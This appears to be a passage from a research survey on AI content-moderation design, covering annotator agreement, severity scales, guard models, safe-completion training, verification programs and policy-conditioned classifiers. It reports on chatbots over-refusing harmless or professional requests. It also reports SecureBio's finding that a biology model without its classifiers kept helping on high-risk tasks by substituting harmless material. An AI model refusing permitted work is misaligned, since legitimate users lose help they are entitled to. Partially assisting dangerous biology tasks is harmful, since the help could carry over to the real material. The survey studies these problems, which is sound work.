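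These results favor a broad category if a platform only has to decide whether to remove a video. Both kinds of protected speech count as "not sexist" under the basic question, and the annotators agreed fairly well about the "not sexist" category as a whole. For that decision, reviewers need not agree on why a video should stay up. The finer labels matter if the platform wants to do more, such as offer support to a person describing abuse.

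Agreement also tends to fall sharply for rare labels. In *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), which covers toxic content in songs, kappa was 0.84 for profanity, 0.64 for violence and almost exactly zero for casteism, which had very few examples. If two people label 1,000 songs and each marks one different song as casteist, they agree on 998 songs and still get a kappa slightly below zero, so a score near zero does not necessarily mean that the labellers were guessing. It still leaves a developer with no reliable examples for training or testing that category, and merging the category into "toxic" would hide this problem without fixing it.

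Other studies found better agreement on finer labels. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.50 when annotators sorted posts into hateful, offensive and neutral, and an average of 0.67 when they divided the hateful posts into violent and non-violent. The tasks differed, since the second covered only posts already labelled as hate, but the results suggest that a concrete distinction can be easier than a vague one. *MexHat* (2026), a set of Mexican Spanish videos, had a kappa of 0.416 for three broad classes and 0.514 for finer labels.

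A coarse label doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators rated prompts on a four-point scale of harm, and most disagreements were between neighbouring points. Reducing the scale to two classes should remove many of these disagreements, yet kappa was still only 0.55. The researchers had chosen prompts that a strong guard model got wrong, so ordinary prompts would probably give a higher kappa. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models also gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples.

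A broad category may even cause disagreement if people are unsure what belongs in it. Berlin and Swanda gave human annotators the same detailed definitions and 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public safety test. Three annotators disagreed on 30.1% of the conversations for non-violent crime, which covers everything from copyright infringement to making drugs, but on only 2.3% for hate speech, a much narrower category. Breadth is probably only part of the reason. HarmBench has no hate speech section, so "no" was an easy answer for most conversations.

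The same experiment also supports keeping the list of categories short. Berlin and Swanda found that annotators often gave a conversation a neighbouring label, such as financial harm, but did not also mark it as non-violent crime, although both could apply. They also argue that annotators fall back on intuition because people cannot hold detailed definitions in mind. Together, the studies suggest that a few clearly separated categories are easier to apply than many overlapping ones, but merging categories helps little if the new boundary is vague.

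### False claims to exceptions

An exception gives people a reason to pretend they qualify for it. If a platform bans sexual images but permits medical ones, someone who wants to post pornography can add a medical caption. Writing one takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying even if the chance of success is small.

A classifier's accuracy before an exception takes effect may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy afterwards. In the 1,000-image example, the "medical" label stopped being worthwhile once more than about 39% of sexual images were mislabelled as medical. An error rate that starts at 20% could pass that point without any change to the model, because posters learn which captions get sexual images labelled as medical. Chatbots that permit fiction have the same problem, and Berlin and Swanda list abuse presented as role-play among the hard cases for their harassment category.

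If the platform abolished the exception, it would end the false claims but also refuse all the honest ones. It could instead make it harder to claim the exception falsely, for example by asking for proof that an account belongs to a hospital. A hospital can easily supply this, but a patient who wants to show others a mastectomy scar probably cannot.

Fennell suggests in *Sizing Up Categories* that a larger, more mixed category can sometimes reduce the incentive to cheat, because belonging to it brings disadvantages as well as benefits. Insurance against a single risk attracts people who know they face it. A policy that pays out both to people who die early and to people who outlive their savings has less of this problem, since few people expect both. A platform could similarly put all nude images, whether medical or sexual, behind an age check and leave them out of its recommendations. A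 false medical caption would then gain the poster nothing, but a cancer charity's photographs would reach fewer of the people who might need them.

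## The case for loosening the tie between label and response

A platform can change how it responds to a label without changing the label itself, for example by requiring an age check for every nude image. The argument for this is that many failures blamed on poor categories come from a rule that one label always triggers one response. If a platform can only remove a post or leave it up, it has no good option when the label is doubtful. If it can also add a warning, check the viewer's age or ask a person to review the post, it can limit the damage without defining a new category and training a classifier to recognise it.

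In the earlier example of 900 sexual and 100 medical images, removing everything gave a total penalty of 500. Suppose the platform can instead put every flagged image behind a warning screen. The penalty might be 0.1 for each sexual image, because some people will click through and regret it, and 0.5 for each medical image, because some people who need it will turn back. The total is then 90 + 50 = 140. The more accurate version of the "medical" label gave a total of 165, so with these numbers the platform does better using a warning screen with one label than keeping the old responses and adding a second label.

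Adding a response can't raise the lowest achievable total penalty, because the platform can ignore it, but it may not lower that total either. If each sexual image behind a warning screen carried a penalty of 0.5, the total would be 500 again. Medical images would also carry a higher penalty on a platform whose warning screens keep posts out of recommendations. Some fields offer better compromises than others. A driving system can slow down for an obstacle it can't classify, but half of a dangerous recipe may still be dangerous.

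### Severity scales

A classifier can support several responses by rating how severe a case is. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rates text from 0 to 7 for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The rating is meant to reflect how serious the consequences of showing the content would be. For violence, a sentence about lions and tigers killing one another is rated 1 and a bomb threat against a hospital is rated 7. A developer could allow levels 0 and 1, show a warning at 2 and 3, send 4 and 5 to a reviewer and block the rest. A children's game and a crime fiction site could use the same classifier with different thresholds.

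Blocking everything above a set severity level works well when the right response gets steadily stricter as the rating rises, but for self-harm it doesn't. Microsoft's example of level 3 is a person who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice, while an insult telling someone to kill themselves is at level 5. If a chatbot blocks everything from level 4 up, the request for advice gets through but triggers no offer of help. If it blocks from level 3, it blocks that request too. A developer could attach crisis resources to level 3 alone, but that level also covers prejudiced opinions about self-harm.

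A severity scale is also a set of categories, and it can lack a necessary distinction. Developers can ask for a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which merges neighbouring levels, and the image model offers only this version. In text, the message from the person asking for advice then gets the same rating as a sentence about Oedipus stabbing his eyes. The short scale also merges level 2 of the hate scale, which covers positive or protective statements about an identity group, with level 3, which covers prejudice against one. For images, Microsoft's definition of "low" severity hate includes material from a "No Hate Speech" movement, so a cautious developer who blocks everything rated "low" or higher would remove it.

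### Scores as signals

OpenAI's moderation model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category, which measures the model's confidence that the content belongs in that category, not how severe the content is. In OpenAI's own example, a frame from a war film scores about 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. The frame very probably shows violence, but that alone is a poor guide to whether anyone should hide it. A platform that hid everything above 0.8 could hide this frame and leave up a much nastier picture that scored lower because it was harder to classify.

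OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not "as an automatic blocking decision". Developers can use the scores to log cases, choose which ones people should review, or intervene with accounts that submit flagged content. One reason for caution is that a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag by mentioning the harmful thing it won't help with, so a system that blocked every flagged answer would also block that refusal.

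OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. A developer who sets a different threshold for each of 13 categories would then have 13 thresholds to check after an upgrade.

### Labels for doubtful cases

A scheme can also have a label between safe and unsafe, like Nvidia's "Needs Caution". Ghosh and colleagues added it so that a system would not have to block every ambiguous request. It became the most common label after "Safe", ahead of every single kind of harm, with 3,461 uses in a dataset of about 26,500 examples.

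The Qwen team at Alibaba created a similar label without asking people which cases were doubtful. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the team split its training data in half. On each half, it varied the proportion of safe and unsafe examples to train some models that leaned strict and others that leaned loose. It then ran each model on the half it had not been trained on and labelled a case "controversial" if the strict and loose verdicts conflicted.

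This procedure finds cases near a classifier's boundary, which are not necessarily the ones people disagree about. Unusual wording might make a harmless message look controversial. If two platforms would treat a message differently but the strict and loose models give it the same label, the procedure misses it.

A developer can run the finished guard model in strict mode, which counts controversial cases as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts them as safe. The team compared both modes with a version trained without the extra label. These are its F1 scores for users' prompts, here out of 100:

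| Test | Without the label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI's moderation test | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Nvidia's 2024 test | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Nvidia's 2025 test | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |

The label helps considerably when the mode suits the test's policy, but the wrong mode can be worse than having no such label. The headline result, an average of 90.0 for the largest Qwen3Guard model on seven English prompt tests, uses whichever mode did better on each test. The average would be 86.2 in strict mode throughout and 86.3 in loose mode, both slightly below the 87.0 of a rival model called PolyGuard. A platform that knows its own policy can reasonably choose a mode in advance, but the gain comes from fitting that policy, not from recognising harm better.

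Qwen3Guard's modes, like Nvidia's two versions of Llama Guard, treat doubtful cases as either "safe" or "unsafe" and give them no separate response. SonderMind's middle tier goes further by showing crisis resources while the conversation continues, which neither label would trigger.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Another response is to ask a person, usually when the classifier's confidence is low. How low depends on the cost of each mistake. In the image example, let q be the probability that a flagged image is medical. The expected penalties are:

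remove: 5q

leave up: 1 − q

human review: 0.3

Removal is the best choice when q is below 0.06, leaving the image up is best when q is above 0.70, and review is best in between. The review range extends closer to 0 than to 1 because removing a medical image is five times as bad as leaving up a sexual one. An image that is 93% likely to be sexual is therefore worth reviewing, even though most people would call that high confidence. The calculation also assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities, so that about 7% of images with q = 0.07 are medical.

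A platform rarely has enough reviewers for every case in that range. Suppose they can look at only 200 of the 1,000 images. If the platform can't tell the images apart, it picks 200 at random and removes the other 800. Each review adds 0.3 to the total loss but avoids an average loss of 0.5, so the total falls from 500 to 460.

Human review can also help when the platform has the first, rather poor version of the "medical" label. Using the label alone gave a total loss of 330, and most of the 250 images that got it were sexual. If reviewers check 200 of those 250, each review adds 0.3 to the total but avoids an average loss of 0.72, so the total falls to 246. The same 200 reviews reduce the total by 84 with the label and by 40 without it. Adding responses and improving labels are therefore not always competing options, because a label too inaccurate to trust on its own can still help reviewers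 choose which images to check.

Chatbot users expect a reply within seconds, so a person usually can't read a doubtful message before the system answers. The system has to choose a suitable response on its own, or somebody has to do the checking in advance.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

For a long time, developers mainly trained chatbots to either answer a request or refuse it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this suits openly malicious requests but not dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and harmful purposes. In their example, OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. It answered one in full and refused the other because it inferred different intentions.

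Safe-completion training, an alternative that OpenAI used for GPT-5, is based on whether the model's answer is safe. When GPT-5 received the fireworks request that o3 had answered, it withheld the technical figures, pointed to professional standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to write a checklist of questions for the supplier.

The training has two stages. In the first, a model reads the safety policy for the request's category and writes an example answer in one of three ways:

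- a full answer, if the request is harmless
- general guidance without operational detail, if the topic is restricted but not forbidden
- a refusal with a reason and constructive alternatives, if even partial help would be unsafe

Another model discards unsafe examples. The chatbot then learns from the rest without seeing the policy text, so that it has to recall the policy.

In the second stage, the chatbot practises answering and receives a reward for each answer:

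reward = h × s

The safety score, s, measures how well the answer follows the safety policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Helpfulness, h, also runs from 0 to 1, and an answer can score high by either doing the task or offering useful alternatives. With made-up numbers, a detailed and dangerous answer might have h = 0.9 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1, while safe general guidance with h = 0.6 and s = 1 would earn 0.6. The reward therefore favors the third kind of answer, which was not an option under the old choice between answering and refusing.

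Multiplying the two scores lets the chatbot make up for a minor violation with enough extra help, although Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximum helpfulness within strict safety limits. An answer that slightly breaks the policy, with s = 0.8, earns 0.64 if its helpfulness is also 0.8, which is more than the safe guidance earns.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. Under the old policy, a chatbot refused requests for advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a chatbot may give a broad overview of how car thieves work. If the user states a clear intention to cause harm, it should refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow. The request and its category therefore still affect the response, because each category has its own policy.

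### What safe-completion training achieved

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared GPT-5 with o3, and also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. But GPT-5 was newer and differed from o3 in many other ways, so the smaller pair is better evidence about the training itself. In that pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on harmless and malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity.

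The smaller model's helpfulness, scored from 1 to 4, improved by more than a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on harmless and dual-use ones, where legitimate users have the most to gain. A flat refusal scores 1 and a reply with safety education scores 2, so a model can gain a full point by explaining its refusals without doing any more of the task.

Outside reviewers compared the answers more directly on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, using their own judgement of what was safe and without seeing OpenAI's policy. For the smaller pair of models, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% with refusal training. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%. This is good evidence that a chatbot can do better with more kinds of response, although OpenAI designed and ran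 the whole study.

A harder test used 620 biology prompts. For some, a detailed answer might help someone cause harm, while others only looked dangerous. The smaller safe-completion model was as safe as its counterpart and about half a point more helpful. Among the larger models' unsafe answers, another model rated 14.7% of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The Qwen team reached a compatible result with a different reward. When it rewarded a small model only for answers that its guard model rated safe, the model refused 96.6% of test requests. Adding a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing cut refusals to 5.3%, while the share of answers that an independent guard model rated safe fell only from 100% to 98.1%. By a second judge's ratings, that share fell from 99.7% to 86.5%, so the measured loss of safety depends heavily on the judge.

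Partial help can also go wrong. By late 2026, OpenAI was combining its models' own safety training with separate biology classifiers that can block a request. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the model with those classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of requests on a test of high-risk biology tasks. In some cases it replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, warned that this help could still apply to the dangerous material. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request, and versions with full production safeguards had blocked them all from the start. SecureBio does not attribute the model's behaviour to safe-completion training, but the behaviour shows why a plain refusal is sometimes better.

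*ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious. It keeps the line between requests to answer and requests to refuse, and adds an explanation and suggested alternatives to the refusal. This avoids the risk of helping too much, but a legitimate user whose request is refused still doesn't get the answer.

### How often chatbots refuse harmless requests

Early tests such as XSTest and OR-Bench drew attention to chatbots of the time that refused harmless questions because the questions resembled harmful ones. OR-Bench covered 32 earlier models and found that those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones.

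In *BioTIER*, a newer test covering biology, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists write 542 questions, including 144 that a chatbot should always answer. Some of the 144 mention dangerous subjects but ask only for general or widely known information. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives results for Beam and several other models. Needless refusal has nearly disappeared on this test, with Beam answering 97.2% of the harmless questions and the other models answering between 97.7% and 100%.

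Separate classifiers may stop a question that a chatbot's model would answer, so using the chatbot can be very different from using the model alone. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Blocked requests went instead to Opus 5, a weaker model that could give less help to someone planning an attack.

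This view recommends intermediate responses such as sending a request to a weaker model. Anthropic says this approach let it release Fable 5 without waiting weeks or months for a better classifier. However, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models had customers who wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

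Anthropic achieved the improvement by making the classifier draw better distinctions, without changing the response. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, created new training data and retrained it. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%, and everyday questions about health and education benefited most. The milder response had made the broad category tolerable for a while, but most of these users got what they wanted only after Anthropic narrowed the category.

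### Bringing in who is asking

The right response to a request can depend on who is asking. Marshall and colleagues divide the questions in their test into three sets. They recommend that a chatbot refuse the 249 highest-risk questions, with possible exceptions for specially vetted biosecurity evaluators, and answer the 144 harmless ones for anyone. The remaining 149 concern dual-use research, and they recommend answering these for verified scientists but not for the general public. A classifier that reads only the question cannot tell who is asking, so adding categories would not let it follow this last recommendation.

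The test assumes that an ordinary member of the public is asking, so it counts a refusal of any of those 149 questions as correct. If a virologist asks one for legitimate work and is refused, the refusal is not counted as needless. The high scores on harmless questions are therefore weak evidence of how chatbots treat professionals. After the August update, Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals more permissive safeguards on other Claude models.

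Cybersecurity companies need similar access, since finding a flaw to fix it can require the same skills as exploiting it. Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its general models block most cybersecurity work. They still allow some defensive tasks, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists secure code review, fixing known problems and looking for vulnerabilities in one's own source code. The models may block work such as analysing malware, so professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks.

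Applicants identify themselves and their organisation, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. That would be too slow for a single message but is reasonable for an account, because one decision can cover thousands of later requests. Verification moves some of the human checking to a time when no user is waiting for a response to a request.

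The program still needs later checks. It requires human review of automated safety flags by default, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access. Anthropic also bans some activities at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request that states a malicious intention. It warns that approved users may still be refused or blocked. A search found no figures on how many flags reviewers can handle, so it is hard to tell how far the program could grow.

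OpenAI has separated access by model. In September, The Hacker News reported in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026) that OpenAI had limited GPT-6 Astra to code review and patching after tests showed it could develop exploits. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a specialised model that can find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities. OpenAI trained it to stay within the scope researchers set and is expanding access for trusted defenders.

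These programmes work best for people who can prove what they do. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, and the highest requires an in-depth review in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic also considers an organisation's legal environment and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A skilled researcher without an institution may be no more dangerous than one at a large company but has less evidence to offer, a problem similar to that of the patient who can't prove that a mastectomy photograph is medical.

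Identity is also only partial evidence of intent. A verified user can misuse access, or someone else can take over the account. SecureBio notes that developers may switch off classifiers for trusted users and recommends keeping the model's own refusals as another safeguard.

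## The case for written policies in place of fixed categories

Anthropic had to retrain its biology classifier to stop it from blocking so many harmless questions. With a policy-conditioned guard model, rewriting the policy might have been enough, because such a model reads the policy text along with each case. The developer can change the distinctions the model draws by editing that text.

If the filter that flags 900 sexual and 100 medical images used the written policy "remove nude images", the platform could add "unless they show a medical examination or teach people about their health", and the model would apply the new wording to the next image. A classifier with fixed categories would first need examples of medical images, just as Roblox had to generate examples for rules it had already written.

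One model can also serve platforms with different rules because each platform supplies its own policy, so there is no need for separate strict and permissive versions like the two Nvidia trained. A platform can test a draft rule by running the model on last month's posts with the old and new wording, then asking people to read the posts where the verdicts differ.

Written policies help only if the model follows them. Guard models learn from large amounts of safety data, and one trained on thousands of nude images labelled "unsafe" may keep blocking such images even when the policy allows them.

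### How the models read a policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that anyone can download and run. A developer supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than these models, and that it is hard to run this much reasoning on every post on a platform.

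DynaGuard applies user-written policies to conversations with chatbots, and can either answer immediately or reason first. The policies don't have to concern harm in the usual sense. An airline could write a rule against promising refunds, which no general list of harms would include.

*SingGuard* describes a model with default rules that an operator can switch off, rewrite or add to. In its slow mode, the model goes through the current rules one by one, marks each as broken, not broken or not applicable, and then gives a verdict with the title of the broken rule. The title lets a platform attach a different response to each rule, such as a warning for one and removal for another. If a model returned only "safe" or "unsafe", the platform would have just two labels to act on, however detailed its policy.

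The developers trained the model on the same content under different rules so that it wouldn't rely on memorised categories. They widened or narrowed a rule, added an exemption or changed the evidence it required, and then worked out the correct label again. They also reworded rules and changed their titles. The whole training set had about 2.5 million text examples and 600,000 with images. The operator can skip retraining only because of this extensive earlier training.

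The developers then tested the model on 2,000 cases in which the current rules confirmed or reversed the usual verdict. The table compares its accuracy with that of Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model.

| Usual verdict → verdict under the current rules | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, slow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe → unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe → safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe → safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
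| Safe → unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Average | 64.7% | 74.2% |

SingGuard is better at enforcing prohibitions, including new ones, though it still missed 43% of the content that only a new rule forbade. It was no better than the general model at allowing content that the policy had stopped forbidding. A platform that wants to allow medical images needs a model that can do this. The comparison is a little unfair to SingGuard, because the general model called most things safe, so it got many of these cases right, possibly without using the rules. The test also removed the relevant rule altogether, and a model might handle a written exception better or worse.

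### Meta's newer enforcement systems

Meta began deploying more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram in early 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes them as tools built on large language models. Such models can read a policy with each post, but Meta did not say in its March 2026 announcements whether its systems do this.

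Meta (2026) plans to extend the systems across its apps over the next few years, once they consistently outperform its current methods. It also plans to rely less on outside moderation companies. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and reduced the error rate by more than 60%. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta did not publish sample sizes with these figures.

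According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people will still make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account, and experts will continue to write the policies. The Community Standards, Meta's public rules, are not changing as part of the shift toward AI enforcement. Better enforcement of the same rules would mean fewer misapplied categories, but it would not help where the rules treat two posts alike that need different responses.

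### A test in which the policy changes and the image stays the same

A guard model can do well on an ordinary safety test without reading the policy, because most policies forbid similar things. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) introduced PolicyShiftBench, a test designed to catch this. It has 2,000 cases but only 265 images. Each image appears with seven or eight different sets of policies on average, and for 262 of the images the correct verdict is "allow" in some cases and "block" in others.

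The test covers seven areas: nudity, violence, regulated goods, brands and copyright, cultural and religious sensitivity, privacy, and text in images. It has 28 policies written for settings such as a social network, a children's site or a medical reference work. In each case, the model reads seven policies, one for each area, and should block the image if any of them forbids it.

Nobody decided the 2,000 verdicts one at a time. Three AI models first answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it showed exposed nipples or had a medical purpose, and the majority answer counted. All three agreed on 97.5% of the answers. A program then applied each policy as an explicit rule. For an adult nude with no other relevant features, the medical policy comes down to:

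block if (exposed genitals or nipples) and not (medical or educational)

The five nudity policies give quite different results for three ordinary images, assuming that each has no other feature the rules mention:

| Policy | Breast examination photo showing a nipple | Nude in a classical painting | Person in a bikini |
|---|---|---|---|
| General social media | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Family-safe | Block | Block | Block |
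| Medical and educational | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Lingerie shop | Block | Block | Allow |
| Creative community | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The image is the same each time, so any change in the verdict must come from the rule. Human auditors considered 95% of the verdicts they checked reasonable.

### The Policy Shift Score

Accuracy can be misleading on a test like this. A model that blocked the painting under all five policies would be right three times out of five, even if the policies had no effect on its decisions.

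Song and colleagues therefore introduced the Policy Shift Score. For each image and area, they pair every policy that allows the image with every policy that forbids it, and a pair counts only if the model judges both correctly. The painting has two allowing policies and three forbidding ones, which makes six pairs. A model that always blocks it gets none of them. A model that is right about one allowing policy and all three forbidding ones gets three, or 50%. In general, the score for an image is:

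(share of allowing policies judged correctly) × (share of forbidding policies judged correctly)

The final score averages these results over all images and areas. Choosing every verdict by coin toss would give a score of about 25 out of 100.

Song and colleagues also trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, on 16 of the 28 policies. The table shows separate results for the 12 policies it was not trained on.

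| | Accuracy, all | Policy Shift Score, all | Accuracy, 12 new policies | Policy Shift Score, 12 new policies | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 1.6 | 50.7 | 1.1 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 18.8 | 53.5 | 11.8 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 45.5 | 68.9 | 48.4 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 50.6 | 78.3 | 55.9 | 5.96 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 72.1 | 69.9 | 70.4 | 0.16 |
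| Humans | 89.0 | not measured | 90.0 | not measured | not measured |

Llama Guard 4 scored far below chance, which means it gave nearly every image the same verdict whatever the policy. Another guard model, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, would have looked moderately capable on an ordinary test, with an F1 of 59.2, but its Policy Shift Score of 3.2 shows that it hardly responded to the policies.

The human figure is accuracy, so it can't be compared directly with a Policy Shift Score. If people's mistakes were random, 89% accuracy would correspond to a score of about 79 (0.89 × 0.89), but nobody measured that score for people. People got about one case in ten wrong even with the policy in front of them, so some of these policies are hard for anyone to apply.

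On the 12 new policies, GPT-5.4 and Gemini had far higher Policy Shift Scores than any of the existing guard models that Song and colleagues tested. The best of those guard models scored 10.2, and Claude scored only slightly higher, at 11.8. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger general-purpose models, which may do better still.

### An inverted rule

PolicyShiftGuard has the highest overall score, but the results on the 12 new policies are a fairer comparison, because a developer who edits a policy gives the model one it has not seen before. On those 12, Gemini was more accurate (78.3% against 69.9%), but PolicyShiftGuard still had the higher Policy Shift Score.

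Much of the gap in accuracy comes from a single policy, written for a service that checks people's identities. It allows images of identity documents or bank cards and blocks everything else, including holiday photos and selfies. The other privacy policies do roughly the reverse. On the 150 privacy cases that used this policy, Gemini was right in 92.0%, GPT-5.4 in 51.3%, Claude in 17.3% and PolicyShiftGuard in 15.3%. Without those cases, PolicyShiftGuard's accuracy on the new policies rises to about 80%, ahead of Gemini's at about 76%.

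The Policy Shift Score probably misses this failure because it requires pairs of policies that disagree about an image, and the new set has only one privacy policy. A developer should therefore look at both measures and at results for individual rules.

A bank's upload page needs a rule like the inverted one, which lists what is permitted instead of what is forbidden. A person can understand such a rule from one sentence, but PolicyShiftGuard had learned to apply policies that list forbidden things, and it mostly failed on the inverted kind.

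### Training on pairs

Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard in two stages. In the first, they trained it on images with full sets of policies, changing the policies' order and labels from one example to the next. This kept the model from learning, for instance, that the first policy is always about nudity.

The second stage used 1,908 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair have the same image, but one comes with a policy that forbids it and the other with a policy that allows it. The model gives each example a score for "violates the policy", and part of the training penalty depends on the gap between the two scores:

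penalty = max(0, m − (score under the forbidding policy − score under the allowing policy))

Here m is the smallest gap that avoids a penalty. If m were 1, scores of 2.0 and 1.8 would give a penalty of 0.8, and scores of 2.0 and 0.5 would give none. The model can't reduce this penalty by becoming stricter or more lenient about the image in general, because that moves both scores together, so it has to respond to the difference between the policies.

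The comparison between scores mattered more than the extra examples. When Song and colleagues trained the 7B model on the same pairs without this penalty, its average F1 fell from 72.9 after the first stage to 59.2, whereas the full method raised it to 76.9.

Even the full method involved a trade-off. In the second stage, the 7B model's Policy Shift Score rose from 57.5 to 70.4 on the new policies but fell from 83.1 to 73.8 on the familiar ones. A platform that expects to edit its rules often would probably accept this. The 3B model gained almost nothing from the second stage, and its score on the new policies fell slightly.

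The method could help with the exceptions that platforms care about. A developer could pair the same medical photograph with two policies, one with a medical exception and one without. The developer would have to collect examples and retrain the classifier, which written policies were supposed to avoid, but might have to do so only once for exceptions in general.

### Whether the skill carries over

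*PolicyShiftGuard* changes the policy and keeps the image. SafeEditBench, from Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, changes both. It has 62 pairs of images, each made up of an unsafe image and an AI-edited copy without the unsafe detail, such as one with a camera in place of a weapon. People labelled the images under five policies:

- L1 is the most permissive, and no image in the set breaks it.
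- L2 allows sexually suggestive content but forbids extreme violence and the promotion of self-harm.
- L3 and L4 are close to mainstream standards.
- L5 is the most restrictive and forbids even a kiss, so 59% of the images break it.

The odd policies are useful because a model can't get them right by relying on common standards. However, a model that never blocked anything would score perfectly under L1, and 62 pairs are too few to distinguish models with similar scores.

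Song and colleagues ran SafeEditBench on their own model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, and several others, averaging the F1 scores for safe and unsafe images. PolicyShiftGuard-7B scored 61.7, though it was not trained on this test's policies. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, scored 48.7, and all six existing guard models they tested scored lower than that. A likely explanation, from Piao and colleagues, is that training a model under one fixed policy can damage its ability to follow instructions. A company that buys a specialised guard model may therefore find that it recognises familiar harms well but is worse at applying the company's own rules.

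Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tested directly whether training on policies helps. They built a small guard model from 1,000 safety cases, rewriting each as a prompt, an answer, a conversation and records of AI agents at work. This training data contained no policies. They then trained another version with added examples based on policies from PolicyGuardBench, which asks whether an agent's actions broke a given policy. The F1 scores were:

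| Test | Without policies in training | With policies in training |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench (policies for agents) | 64.8 | 70.3 |
| DynaBench (policies for conversations) | 74.9 | 75.3 |
| ATBench (agents, no separate policy) | 66.4 | 66.5 |

The added training helped mainly on the test that its policies came from. It barely changed the score on DynaBench, which also tests models on following written policies. Specialised models show a similar pattern. PolicyGuard-4B scored 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench and 72.0 on DynaBench, while DynaGuard-4B scored 59.3 and 75.5 on the same two benchmarks. GPT-5.2, a general model, did well on both, with 81.8 and 76.9.

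Reading different kinds of policy therefore seems to take different skills, at least for small models. A model that follows a list of forbidden images may fail to follow a list of permitted ones, or rules for an agent's actions. A developer who makes an unusual edit should test the edited rule on its own, as the four mislabelled cases in the Jev-Guard experiment also suggested.

### What a written policy can leave out

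Even a model that follows its policy perfectly will miss any distinction the policy doesn't make. SingGuard may label a risk "safe" if no current rule covers it, so risks that the policy's writer forgot can still be mixed in with safe content, as they were under fixed categories. If a platform copied its policy from one of the taxonomies that Egal and Taskin audited, a child's report of abuse would still have no rule of its own.

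A written policy can easily be ambiguous, as an example from PolicyShiftBench shows. Its general social media policy blocks exposed nipples except in art, sport or cultural settings, but it also allows "medical/educational content". A photograph that shows how to examine a breast fits both rules. The program behind the test blocks it, so a model that allowed the photograph would lose marks for a reasonable reading of the policy. Other policies in the benchmark include an exception for medical images, but this one leaves the case unclear.

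Fixing the text would take a minute, which is the main advantage of written policies. But somebody first has to notice the problem, and it won't show in the output of a model that gives a confident verdict either way.

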